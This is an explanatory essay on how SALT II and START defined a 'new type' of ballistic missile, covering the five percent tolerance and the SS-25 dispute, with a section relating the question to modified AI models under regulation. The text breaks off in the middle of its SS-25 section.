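# "New type" rules for ballistic missiles in SALT II and START, and their use for modified AI models

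## Missiles, AI models and the question of what counts as new

A "new type" rule in arms control sets how much a weapon can change before a treaty treats it as a different weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such rules for long-range ballistic missiles in SALT II (1979) and START (1991). Under both, officials compare a changed missile's dimensions and weights with those recorded for an earlier missile and check whether any difference exceeds a stated limit. The limit for most measurements in SALT II was five percent, and the United States later accused the Soviet Union of breaking the rule with a missile that NATO called the SS-25. Artificial intelligence models raise a similar question because developers constantly retrain and adjust them. Any law or agreement that attaches duties to new models needs a way to distinguish them from revised ones.

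The missile history involves four agreements. SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, is the common name for two documents that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It was to run to the end of 1985, according to the text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, but the United States never ratified it. START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, dates from 31 July 1991, according to *START I Treaty*, a summary by the parliamentarians' network PNND. The break-up of the Soviet Union delayed its entry into force until 1994, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START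 I)* (2022). It expired on 5 December 2009. The United States and Russia signed its successor, New START, on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Its term ended in February 2026.

### The parts of a ballistic missile

A ballistic missile burns its engines only at the start of its flight and then coasts to the target along an arc. A land-based ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 km is an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that this is the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. A submarine-launched ballistic missile, or SLBM, works the same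 way but can be launched from much closer to its target.

Most of the missile is propellant, divided among stages. Each stage has its own engine and drops away when it burns out, so that the next one does not have to push an empty casing. An ICBM has up to three stages, and the powered part of its flight lasts two to five minutes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *How Do Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles Work?* (2017). Under START I's definitions, which the Federation of American Scientists publishes, a section with an engine is a stage only if it can add more than 1,000 metres per second to the speed of whatever sits on top of it. This excludes the small steering engines near the nose.

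The propellant is either solid or liquid. Solid fuel is stored ready in the casing and needs little maintenance, which suits missiles that crews must launch quickly or move by truck. Liquid fuel is more efficient, lifts a heavier load and allows better control of the thrust, but it needs complicated machinery and the missile may have to be fuelled before launch. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The technical side of missiles* describes these trade-offs. The fuelling delay mattered less for the Soviet silo missiles of the 1970s, whose liquid propellants could stay in the tanks for years. Switching from one kind of fuel to the other means rebuilding most of the missile, and the new missile may well be mobile enough for an army to hide in a forest.

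The front section sits above the last stage and holds one or more reentry vehicles, which each carry a warhead and survive the heat of reentering the atmosphere. It may also hold decoys and a shroud that protects everything on the way up. Early missiles carried one reentry vehicle, while later ones carried several that could strike separate targets, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles). The usual design puts a small powered platform, or "bus", on top of the last stage. The bus separates once the stage has burned out. It then manoeuvres onto a path towards one target, releases a reentry vehicle, and repeats the process for the next target until it is empty.

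### What size and weight reveal

A missile's length and diameter determine how much propellant it can hold. The volume of a cylinder is proportional to its length and to the square of its diameter, so a missile ten percent longer than its predecessor holds about ten percent more propellant, and one ten percent wider holds 21 percent more. Most of a missile's launch-weight, its fully loaded weight at launch, is propellant, so launch-weight gives a rough idea of the total energy available.

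Military planners worried most about throw-weight. SALT II defines it as the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the devices that release and aim them, and the decoys with their release gear. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Glossary of Strategic Arms Terminology* notes that before MIRVs, throw-weight helped analysts predict the power of a missile's single warhead. After MIRVs, it also limited how many warheads the missile could carry. The American analysis of START I in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol* therefore treats a limit on the growth of throw-weight as a limit on "warhead-carrying potential". A throw-weight figure is of little use without a stated range, because any missile can carry a heavier load over a shorter distance.

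This mattered because a small number of missiles could destroy a much larger number of silos, the underground tubes that hold missiles. The Soviet SS-18, the heaviest ICBM of its day, had flown with as many as ten reentry vehicles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* considers an attacker who has to use two warheads on each silo. On that assumption, one SS-18 could destroy five silos, and two hundred could destroy a thousand. The United States had 1,054 ICBMs, by Atomic Archive's count. No planner would have relied on every warhead arriving and working, as this calculation assumes, but historians at the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office similarly judged that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs and large throw-weights could have wiped out the most accurate American ones.

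The same historians, though, trace that threat to large throw-weight, MIRVs and better accuracy. Dimensions and weights don't measure accuracy. A state can put a much better guidance system into an old missile, and may make it far more dangerous, while barely changing its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. These four measurements are therefore imperfect proxies for military value.

### Why treaties count by type

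Neither superpower could look inside the other's missiles, so their negotiators wrote limits for whole types. Under SALT II, once any missile of a type had flown with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as a MIRVed missile, including those that carried a single warhead. This spared both sides an argument over each silo, but it made the boundaries between types very important, because they determined how each missile was counted.

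Governments modify their missiles over time, however, as motors age, suppliers change, and engineers find improvements. SALT II expressly allowed both sides to modernise and replace their weapons. If a treaty restricts new types without defining "new", a government can replace its missile piece by piece, keep the old name, and deny that anything new exists. If the definition is too strict, the routine replacement of a motor becomes a violation. A treaty needs a definition between these extremes, and both governments must be able to tell whether a missile counts as new under it.

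Each side watches the other with what the treaties call national technical means. These are a state's own photographic satellites, radars and electronic listening stations, which operate from outside the other side's territory. The Congressional Research Service points out that both governments would run these systems without any treaty because they supply ordinary intelligence. In SALT I, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. SALT II repeated both promises and relied largely on the same methods, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*. Only later treaties introduced inspectors on the ground.

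A missile's length and diameter are much easier to observe in this way than its weight. A satellite may photograph the missile or its container in the open, and analysts can then estimate both dimensions from the picture. Good evidence of weight comes from telemetry, the stream of measurements that a missile transmits to its engineers during a test flight. Citizendium's *National technical means of verification* describes telemetry as especially valuable for judging throw-weight. Because force equals mass times acceleration, an analyst who can estimate a stage's thrust and read its acceleration can calculate the mass it is pushing.

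### The five parts of a rule

Any rule that separates an old type from a new one needs a baseline, a set of parameters, a tolerance, a consequence and someone who decides. All five are easy to identify in a minor SALT II rule that barred a side modernising a silo from increasing the silo's original internal volume by more than 32 percent.

The baseline was the volume of the silo on 26 May 1972, or on the day it became operational if that came later. A fixed baseline prevents an owner from getting around the limit through a series of small changes. If a rule allows changes of up to five percent but compares each version only with the one before, five successive increases of four percent are all permitted, and the result is 22 percent larger than the original. If each version is compared with the original, the second increase already exceeds the limit. Governments also have to record the original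 values, because they cannot agree on a percentage change if they disagree about the starting point. Before signing START I, the two sides exchanged a database that included the technical characteristics of their missiles, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* describes.

The silo rule limited volume, so the owner could choose whether to dig deeper or wider. The whole allowance would allow 32 percent more depth or a little under 15 percent more diameter. Choosing parameters is a compromise between what matters and what the other side can measure, and the choice has side effects. The SALT talks concentrated on launchers rather than warheads. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, this hastened the spread of multiple warheads, though the superpowers would probably have adopted them eventually anyway. When a treaty caps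 the number of launchers, the obvious response is to fit more warheads onto each one.

The tolerance has to be wide enough to cover ordinary variation between production copies and error in the other side's measurements. If the limit were two percent and instruments were accurate only to five percent, governments would accuse each other of violations that neither could prove. If the tolerance is too wide, a militarily important change will fit within it. Engineering constraints narrow the range of sensible figures, and negotiators choose a figure within that range.

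If a silo passed the limit, its owner had broken the treaty. For a missile that counts as a new type, the consequence depends on the treaty, which may ban new types, limit how many are allowed, or simply record them with their own numbers. Governments argue accordingly. One that faces a ban will insist that its missile is an old one with improvements, but if new types get some advantage, such as a more convenient warhead count, it has every reason to stress how much has changed.

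Under SALT II, each government judged the other's compliance using its own national technical means. It could raise doubts in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that the two sides had set up in December 1972. The commission could consider a question, but the treaty gave neither it nor any court the power to impose an answer on a government that disagreed. The Congressional Research Service calls the evaluation stage of verification, in which a government judges whether the other side has complied, "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because the wording may be unclear and the data will almost always leave some doubt. Setting a limit as a percentage leaves less room for argument, but still leaves some.

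### The same question for AI models

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers, which a computer program adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers first produce a base model through one large training run on an enormous body of text. Post-training follows, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the program rewards the model's better answers. The usual measure of the effort is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes. OpenAI reported about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020. One base model can yield many released models. The Chinese company DeepSeek built both a general assistant, V3, and a model for step-by-step reasoning, R1, on the same base. When a developer publishes a model's numbers, other companies and hobbyists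 can train the model further and release their own versions.

A regulator who writes a rule for "new" AI models faces the same problem as the treaty drafters. If every adjustment makes a model new, the rule will create too much paperwork, but if only a new base model counts, a developer can change an existing one a great deal without triggering the rule. Changes to models are harder to measure than changes to missiles in at least one respect, because a satellite can photograph a missile's length, while an outsider who uses a model over the internet sees only its answers. The baseline also needs to be chosen carefully. It could be the original base model or the version customers were using last week, and small updates every few weeks can add up to a large change.

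## 1972 to 1979: how SALT II came to define a new missile by five percent

SALT I had no rule on new types of missile. Its offensive half, the *Interim Agreement* (1972), barred both sides from starting to build more fixed ICBM launchers for five years, but let them modernise and replace the missiles in their existing launchers. The main restriction was that neither side could convert a launcher for a light ICBM into one for a modern heavy ICBM. American officials had the Soviet SS-9 in mind. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes from the same month as the agreement, lists "a freeze specifically on heavy missiles" among what the United States had obtained.

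### The missile that SALT I let through

The two delegations never agreed on what made a missile heavy. On the day of signature, the American delegation formally stated its regret about this and gave its own definition. The United States would treat as heavy any ICBM with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service on either side. The Soviet Union had not accepted this definition, and even if it had, there would still have been much room for disagreement about what "significantly" meant.

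They did agree not to "significantly" increase a silo's dimensions while modernising it, and the chief negotiators, Gerard Smith and Vladimir Semenov, recorded that this meant no more than "10-15 percent". The phrase didn't settle whether a side could increase both depth and width by that much. A silo 15 percent deeper has 15 percent more volume, one 15 percent wider has 32 percent more, and one enlarged by 15 percent both ways has 52 percent more. Paul Nitze, a member of the American team, told Congress in 1972 that the limit allowed 15 percent in one dimension only, or possibly in a combination of the two. His testimony appears in *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. SALT II later removed the ambiguity by limiting the increase in volume to 32 percent.

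The larger problem was that limiting the size of silos did not limit the size of missiles. The largest light ICBM of 1972 was the Soviet SS-11, with a volume of 69 cubic metres. By early 1975 American officials had established that the Soviet Union was replacing it with the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, or 45 percent more. Yet American intelligence had not found silos enlarged beyond the agreed 10 to 15 percent. The SS-19 did not use "cold launch", a technique that allows a larger missile in a silo of the same size. Compressed air throws the missile out of the silo before its engine lights, so the silo needs less empty space for exhaust. The Heritage study also quotes the defence analyst Colin Gray, who put the gain in usable diameter at up to 50 percent.

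In February 1978 the Carter administration sent the Senate Foreign Relations Committee its account of the SS-19 dispute, which the Heritage Foundation reproduces in part. Officials wrote that the missile's size was not a violation. The Soviet delegation had said throughout SALT I that the agreement did not need a definition of "heavy", and had made clear that it disagreed with the American one. The United States had raised the matter anyway, to show how important it considered the distinction in the SALT II talks then under way.

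Heritage took a harsher view, arguing that the ambiguities in SALT I came from Soviet interest in missiles then under development rather than from accidents of negotiation. That may well be right about Soviet motives, but the Americans signed knowing that the Soviets rejected their definition, and they said so the same day, so it is difficult to call the SS-19 a deception.

SALT II put the dividing line between light and heavy ICBMs in the agreed text and based it on measurements of the missile itself. It defined a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed when the treaty was signed. That ICBM was the SS-19, so the missile that had prompted the complaint now set the upper limit for light ICBMs.

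### Bargaining over new types

The two sides agreed to limit new types before they had defined them. Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on a framework for SALT II at Vladivostok in November 1974, and according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, it already included limits on deploying new types of strategic arms. A year later the delegations had a joint draft, with brackets around any wording that only one side supported. The draft of 13 November 1975, reproduced in the American paper *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, shows that they had already agreed to "exercise restraint" in developing new types. The article on definitions dealt with launchers, bombers, MIRVs and heavy ICBMs but did not define a new type of ICBM, so the promise of restraint committed the two governments to very little.

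The same draft only partly addressed the problem the SS-19 had exposed. Its definition of a heavy ICBM was still an American proposal in brackets, and it used volume or throw-weight, whereas the final treaty used launch-weight or throw-weight. For silos, the Americans wanted a single limit of 15 percent on the combined increase in depth and diameter, while the Soviet side wanted to keep "10-15" percent.

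After Jimmy Carter took office in 1977, the two governments planned a treaty that would last through 1985, with a protocol of about three years to cover questions they could not yet settle. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the protocol was to include qualitative limits on ICBMs. The Special Coordination Committee, which included the secretaries of state and defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of the CIA, prepared American positions. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* lists "Definitions of new types of ICBMs" first on one agenda. A memorandum by Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski (1978), indicates that by January 1978 officials were also considering an exemption for a new missile with a single reentry vehicle.

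The exemption mattered because each side was developing a new missile. The Soviet Union was working on a single-warhead successor to the SS-11. The United States wanted to keep the option of deploying the MX, a large new ICBM with MIRVs, in the early 1980s, as the New Zealand newspaper Press (1978) reported from the talks. Each government therefore proposed a ban with an exemption written for its own missile, or at least broad enough to cover it.

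Secretary of State Cyrus Vance took a revised American definition of "new type" to Moscow in April 1978. Vance reported in his *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* of 20 April that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had put off answering but tentatively agreed that each side could choose whether its exempt missile carried MIRVs. The next day Gromyko withdrew that agreement. He would accept a ban on new types in the treaty itself, which would last until 1985, only if the exempt missile had a single reentry vehicle. He suggested leaving the definition to the delegations in Geneva. The Americans replied, according to Vance's telegram of 21 April, that there could be no exemption until the two sides had settled the definition.

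They tried again in Geneva in July, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting prints Vance's opening statement. He called the Soviet idea of a single-warhead exemption inequitable, since the United States had "no program and no need" for such a missile. He proposed instead that neither side deploy a new ICBM through 1985, though each could flight-test one. Gromyko dismissed this as a ruse to continue American programmes and block Soviet ones. That afternoon he proposed letting each side test and deploy one new ICBM, with or without MIRVs, and not banning new submarine missiles. In return he wanted the United States to accept the Soviet position on the Backfire bomber, the number of cruise missiles per aircraft and the timing of reductions.

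The final treaty's missile provisions are close to that counter-offer. They allow each side one new type of ICBM, with or without MIRVs, and do not ban new types of SLBM. The Americans got limits on the number of reentry vehicles, which Vance had called an essential part of the package. They had also wanted the definition to restrict changes to individual stages and to the bus, but Article IV(9) sets no separate size limit for either.

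Gromyko described the definition as the question of when modernisation turns an existing type into a new missile, and again left it to the delegations. Vance told him that the United States had made "a major move" towards the Soviet position on it. None of these exchanges includes a percentage, so they explain the exemption much better than the choice of five percent as the tolerance.

### The definition in Article IV(9)

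Under Article IV(9) of SALT II, whose full title begins *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), each side undertook not to flight-test or deploy new types of ICBM, except for one new type of light ICBM. The definition of "new type" is in the agreed statements and common understandings that Carter and Brezhnev signed with the treaty.

The baseline was every ICBM that had flown by 1 May 1979, about seven weeks before the signing, whether or not it was in service. The date never moved, so a country could not get around the limit by enlarging a missile in small steps. But the definition did not tie a changed missile to a particular predecessor. On the natural reading, a country could argue that a missile was not new by matching it to any one type that had flown by that date, however obsolete, as the Soviet Union later did with the SS-25.

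An ICBM was new if it differed from those earlier missiles in any one of six respects: the number of stages, the type of propellant in any stage, the length, the largest diameter, the launch-weight or the throw-weight. Any change in the number of stages or the type of propellant made a missile new, so replacing liquid fuel with solid in a single stage was enough. The other four had to differ by more than five percent.

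The limit applied to decreases as well as increases. For an existing missile with a throw-weight of 600 kg, five percent is 30 kg, so a later version could have a throw-weight from 570 to 630 kg. Suppose that the front section consists of three reentry vehicles of 120 kg each, a 180 kg bus and 60 kg of decoys, and that nothing else about the missile changes.

| Change to the missile | Throw-weight | Difference from 600 kg | Status |
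|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly heavier bus | 625 kg | +4.2% | Existing type |
| Much heavier bus | 640 kg | +6.7% | New type |
| Much lighter bus | 560 kg | −6.7% | New type |
| One reentry vehicle removed | 480 kg | −20% | Existing type |

The last row depends on an exception that let a side fly or deploy a missile with fewer reentry vehicles or decoys than the most its type had carried by 1 May 1979, even if its launch-weight or throw-weight fell by more than five percent. The side could also load less propellant, but only if it had also removed reentry vehicles or decoys and these changes accounted for the whole weight reduction. The exception did not cover additions, but without it, a side that took a warhead off an old missile would have created a forbidden new type.

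The measurements also constrained one another. A missile five percent longer and five percent wider has almost 16 percent more volume. But if launch-weight could rise by only five percent, the designers could not fill the extra space with propellant of the same density.

For existing missiles, "different" meant differing by more than five percent, but the understanding did not state the values from which to measure the difference. The treaty did include a procedure for establishing those values for the permitted new type.

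### Fixing the one permitted new type

A missile under development changes between flights, so the negotiators delayed the five percent limit. Every missile of the permitted type had to have the same number of stages, and the same kind of propellant in each stage, as the first one launched. Length, largest diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight could change until the twenty-fifth launch or the last launch before deployment began, whichever came first. Every later missile of the type had to stay within five percent of the values at that launch.

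This would have let a country fly a light missile 24 times, launch a much heavier one on the twenty-fifth, and claim the heavier one as its baseline. A further rule limited this by requiring each value in the last twelve launches before the cut-off to be within ten percent of the corresponding value in each of the other eleven.

If the lightest throw-weight in those twelve flights was 570 kg, the heaviest could be at most 627 kg. If the owner made the 627 kg flight last, it would set the baseline, and the owner could then deploy missiles with a throw-weight of up to about 658 kg. The heaviest deployed missile could thus exceed the lightest of the twelve tests by about 15.5 percent. This was about three times the 5 percent tolerance, but the owner could use the extra margin only once, and only by flying the heavier missile in view of the other side's radars.

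The owner had to notify the other side promptly of the date of the first launch and of the launch that fixed the values, but did not have to report the values themselves.

Three more limits applied to the permitted type. It had to be a light ICBM, with a launch-weight and throw-weight no greater than those of the heaviest light ICBM in service at signature. It could carry no more than ten reentry vehicles, the most that any ICBM on either side had flown with. After the cut-off launch, it could carry no more reentry vehicles than it had already carried in tests, so a missile that had flown with at most six could not later carry more than six.

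### Changes the rule ignored

The six criteria do not include accuracy, guidance systems, materials, electronics or the explosive power of the warhead. A government could change all of these in an old missile, and the missile would still count as the same type if its measurements stayed within bounds. Article X of the treaty (American Presidency Project collection) permits modernisation and replacement unless another provision forbids them. Neither side therefore needed to use its one exemption to get better guidance.

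The propellant criterion was also coarse. It distinguished only liquid from solid, so an owner could replace a solid fuel with a more energetic one. Using the better fuel to carry more weight could exceed the throw-weight limit, but SALT II defined throw-weight without reference to range. The owner could therefore use the fuel to throw the same 600 kg further without creating a new type.

The negotiators separately closed one such gap, which would have let a government divide an unchanged throw-weight among more, smaller warheads and stay inside the five percent limit. Article IV(10) capped the number of reentry vehicles on each existing type of missile at the most it had flown with by 1 May 1979, which was ten for the SS-18 and six for the SS-19. The American Minuteman III had flown with seven but had never been deployed with more than three, and the United States undertook to stay at three.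 Other provisions set minimum weights for reentry vehicles, including a 50 percent rule that later mattered in the SS-25 dispute.

The drafters also anticipated that a side might rehearse the release of extra warheads without carrying them. They counted every manoeuvre for aiming and releasing a reentry vehicle, "whether or not a reentry vehicle is actually released". A bus that made eleven such manoeuvres with ten reentry vehicles on board would have broken the rule. The rule was well drafted because it limited something that the other side could observe during a test.

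### Whether five percent was measurable

SALT II did not require the parties to exchange missile measurements. They agreed on a data base and committed to updating it in the Standing Consultative Commission, but it covered only the number of weapons in each category. To judge whether a Soviet missile was new, American officials had to compare their own estimates of the old and changed missiles. START I later reduced this problem by requiring both sides to declare technical data.

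A five percent difference between two missiles is hard to detect when the figures for both are uncertain estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts could determine any throw-weight to within five percent. Two identical missiles of 600 kg might then appear as 570 and 630 kg, a difference of more than ten percent. A missile whose throw-weight had grown by eight percent, from 600 to 648 kg, might appear slightly lighter than its predecessor. Observing more flights helps with random errors, which tend to cancel out, but it doesn't correct a mistaken assumption that affects every estimate in the same direction.

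Verification became a major issue in the Senate's ratification hearings in the summer of 1979. In June, an arms control seminar in Ohio rehearsed the hearings with a mock session of the Foreign Relations Committee, which Senator John Glenn, a member of the real committee, attended. Thomas Milburn, a professor of psychology and public policy, and Kenneth Watman, a doctoral student, wrote the main paper on verification, *SALT II* (1979), which defends the treaty's verifiability in detail.

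Milburn and Watman argued that a new ICBM needs between ten and thirty test flights before anyone will rely on it, and that the United States could watch these flights by several independent means. Radars could follow the missile and infer its size and shape. Satellites could detect the exhaust. Ships near the target area could measure the reentry vehicles. Other satellites could intercept telemetry, including fuel-flow readings, which were one way to calculate launch-weight and throw-weight. The United States had just lost its monitoring stations in Iran, which had tracked tests from the Soviet range at Tyuratam, but Milburn and Watman answered that the remaining systems overlapped and that the treaty required less precision than general military intelligence.

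They also calculated the odds of missing a secret new weapon, which has to pass through development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only an even chance of noticing it at each stage, the chance of missing it at all four would be about six percent. This assumes that the four chances are independent, but a state skilled enough to hide one stage would presumably be better than average at hiding the next.

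The more serious weakness is that most of this evidence supports only the claim that the United States would notice a missile it had never seen before. Milburn and Watman say that monitoring of Soviet tests makes the five percent rule verifiable, but they give no margin of error for any of the measurements, so their paper does not show that anyone could distinguish a change of four percent from one of six. They also describe the rule loosely, as a difference in "volume or performance", and place it in the temporary protocol rather than the treaty itself, perhaps because the negotiators had once planned to put it there.

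Defenders of SALT II could fall back on the argument that small violations did not matter much. Milburn and Watman considered verification adequate if it made timely discovery likely enough to deter a significant violation. The United States could also act on suspicion, since it did not have to prove a violation in court. The administration had taken a similar position in its 1978 report to the Senate, conceding that some cheating might go undetected but maintaining that it would discover, in time to respond, any cheating large enough to affect the nuclear balance. The Heritage Foundation replied that Congress was much less likely to approve an agreement that the Soviet Union could evade even partially, and warned about small violations that accumulated.

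The administration's argument is persuasive about the military balance, because a throw-weight six percent above the old value instead of four would hardly have changed the outcome of a war. But the treaty made five percent the boundary between a permitted missile and a prohibited one, and critics will expect a government that has accepted such a boundary to know which side a missile is on.

This difficulty affected throw-weight most, because analysts relied so heavily on telemetry to estimate it, and the Soviet Union had begun to encrypt some of its telemetry. One case, described by Heritage, was the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile built from the first two stages of the SS-16 ICBM. After decoding SS-20 telemetry, American analysts came to believe that the missile had flown with some 2,000 pounds (about 900 kg) of ballast, which they could not have learned from a photograph. With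 fuel in place of the ballast, the SS-20 might have reached intercontinental range. SALT II covered the SS-16 by name, and the Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy it, or to produce its third stage.

In December 1978, Vance and Gromyko negotiated over the encryption of missile telemetry. The Vance (1978) *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* of 22 December shows them working towards a ban on withholding telemetry when this impeded verification, although Gromyko had still not withdrawn the Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. The next day, Vance told him that a Soviet practice of 29 July would count as impeding it. According to the Vance (1978) *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Gromyko did not contradict this and said that he would recommend the modified wording to the Politburo. His silence was only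 a slightly better basis for an agreement than the open disagreement over heavy missiles in 1972.

In the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an American participant who later opposed the treaty calls the December 1978 wording a "Catch 22". Encryption broke the rule only if it hid something the other side needed for verification, but an analyst who could not read a signal would struggle to prove what was in it.

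## 1983 to 1987: the dispute over the Soviet SS-25

Less than four years after signing SALT II, the Soviet Union was testing two unfamiliar ICBMs from Plesetsk, in northern Russia. The first, which carried MIRVs and which the Americans called the SS-24, flew in late October 1982. The Soviet government told the United States that this missile was the one new type the treaty allowed it. The second flew on 8 February 1983, and the Soviet government gave no formal explanation of it. American intelligence soon established that it had three solid-fuel stages and a bus, and that crews could launch it from a vehicle. This was the SS-25, called the SS-X-25 while it was experimental. The chronology comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), a review that is sceptical of most of the American charges.

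When American officials asked about the second missile, Soviet officials replied that it was a modernised SS-13. The Soviet Union had first tested the SS-13 in the mid-1960s. It too had three solid-fuel stages and a single warhead, but its guidance system and motors had so many problems that only 60 entered service. SALT II still allowed it to serve as a baseline. The SS-25 was legal if it passed the five percent test against the SS-13, no matter how modern its internal components were.

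The Senate had never ratified SALT II, which was due to expire at the end of 1985. *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered* (Gertz, Washington Times, 1986) reported that from 1982 both governments observed the treaty as a political commitment rather than a legal obligation. The United States promised not to "undercut" it so long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. James McClure, a Republican senator from Idaho, disliked American compliance with an unratified treaty, but he also held that international law obliged both signatories not to defeat its purpose. On 23 March 1983 he took a letter to the White House accusing the Soviet Union of testing two new ICBMs where the treaty allowed one, according to *McClure Accuses Soviets of Clearly Violating SALT II Treaty* (Office of Senator James A. McClure, 1983).

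### How the accusation hardened

The administration was more cautious at first. Officials said privately in early 1983 that the SS-25 differed substantially from the SS-13 in dimensions and throw-weight. But after a review by several agencies, Reagan said on the day of McClure's letter that it was difficult to have "hard and fast evidence that a treaty has been violated". The administration raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission and, in May, with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

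In January 1984, at the demand of Senate conservatives, the administration sent Congress a report alleging seven Soviet violations of arms control agreements. Officials now called the SS-25 a "probable violation" of the limit on new types, but admitted that they knew too little about the SS-13 to accuse Moscow directly. They did make a direct accusation under a different provision, which set a minimum weight for the reentry vehicle.

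By June 1985 the United States had dropped the word "probable" from its accusation. On 10 June Reagan announced that the country would stay within SALT II at least until the end of the year, and he retired a Poseidon missile submarine to do so. He also declared that the SS-25 violation "cannot be corrected by the Soviet Union", because the treaty banned flight-testing a second new type as well as deploying it, and a test flight cannot be undone. He reserved the right to build a second new American ICBM in response.

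The Soviet government answered the next day through its news agency, Tass. In the statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*, it insisted that "there exists no second new type of a Soviet strategic missile". It said the United States was presenting a modernised SS-13 as new to justify both the MX and the Midgetman, a small mobile missile with one warhead.

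On 22 October 1985 Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, announced that the Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-25, which he called "an unquestionable violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*. A day later Vladimir Lomeiko, a Soviet Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied that no deployment had taken place "that could be considered a breach of SALT II". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact* noted that he did not deny deployment itself. The first SS-25 regiment had gone on duty in July, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *RT-2PM*, a technical profile of the missile under its Soviet name.

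The next public report to Congress, on 23 December 1985, listed nine violations. A secret version went to Reagan the same day, and Gertz obtained details of it. Its drafters, from the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote that more than 20 flight tests had shown the SS-25 to be "a completely different missile" with 50 percent more throw-weight than the SS-13. They added that the new deployments had raised the Soviet total to between 2,522 and 2,544, above the 2,504 that Moscow had undertaken not to exceed. Gertz describes these as warheads, but the treaty's overall totals counted launchers and bombers.

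In 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would exceed SALT II's numerical limits. The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) identifies the SS-25 and the encryption of missile telemetry as two Soviet programmes behind his complaint of "continuing Soviet noncompliance". Weinberger said on 1 June that the Soviet Union had deployed 72 SS-25s and that each was a violation. The treaty would have expired five months earlier under its own terms.

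### The two cases

The best American argument was about throw-weight. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the SS-25's throw-weight 50 percent above that of the SS-13, ten times the permitted difference. Additional flight tests also strengthened the American case. American analysts had seen only four or five flights by March 1984, but more than 20 by the end of 1985. Weinberger's officials also cited differences in size, range and propellant, but only size helped their case much, because the definition ignored range and both missiles used solid fuel.

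Moscow could point to the matching stages and propellant, and to SALT II's definition, which required the old and new missiles to have similar measurements but not to share parts, a factory or a purpose. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported that some analysts thought the SS-25 might not count as a new type for this reason. The United States could have closed this loophole in 1979 by listing which old missiles the Soviet Union could modernise, or by banning work on the SS-13 by name, as it had done with the SS-16. The Federation of American Scientists made this point in 1984, although it also thought the Soviet Union had broken the spirit of the limit.

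The Soviet government said that the Americans had poor data on the SS-13's payload. In June 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, said that the United States had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's, citing technicalities that American officials rejected. The Soviet government would not publish either missile's specifications, which made its complaint hard to accept at face value. Publishing the two throw-weights would have strengthened its case if they were within five percent of each other.

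Independent analysts nevertheless took the complaint seriously. *SALT Shakers* (1985), by Miller, a defence scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cites the Arms Control Association, a private group that supported SALT, as judging that American intelligence on the SS-13 was less solid than on later and more important Soviet missiles. Miller thought the treaty was clear on this question but the evidence was unclear. The Federation went further, writing that the United States had never obtained complete data on the SS-13's launch-weight or throw-weight.

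A Soviet diplomat also made a political argument, telling Time that the United States could hardly be strict about a second new type while it was planning the Midgetman. American officials answered, correctly, that the Midgetman did not yet violate the treaty because it was far from its first flight test. It was still an odd position for the Reagan administration, whose own advisers on nuclear forces, the Scowcroft Commission, favoured small single-warhead mobile missiles because they are hard to find and make poor first-strike weapons.

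### Could a 50 percent gap be a measuring error?

The Federation's account helps explain why the negotiators chose five percent. Early in the SALT II talks, the Carter administration wanted to ban all modifications to ICBMs, including new guidance systems and reentry vehicles. The Pentagon objected because it had modifications of its own in mind. It also became clear that changes smaller than five percent would be hard to detect with aerial photography and remote monitoring. The tolerance was therefore close to the limit of what either side could observe, and American monitoring had been less capable when the SS-13 was flown.

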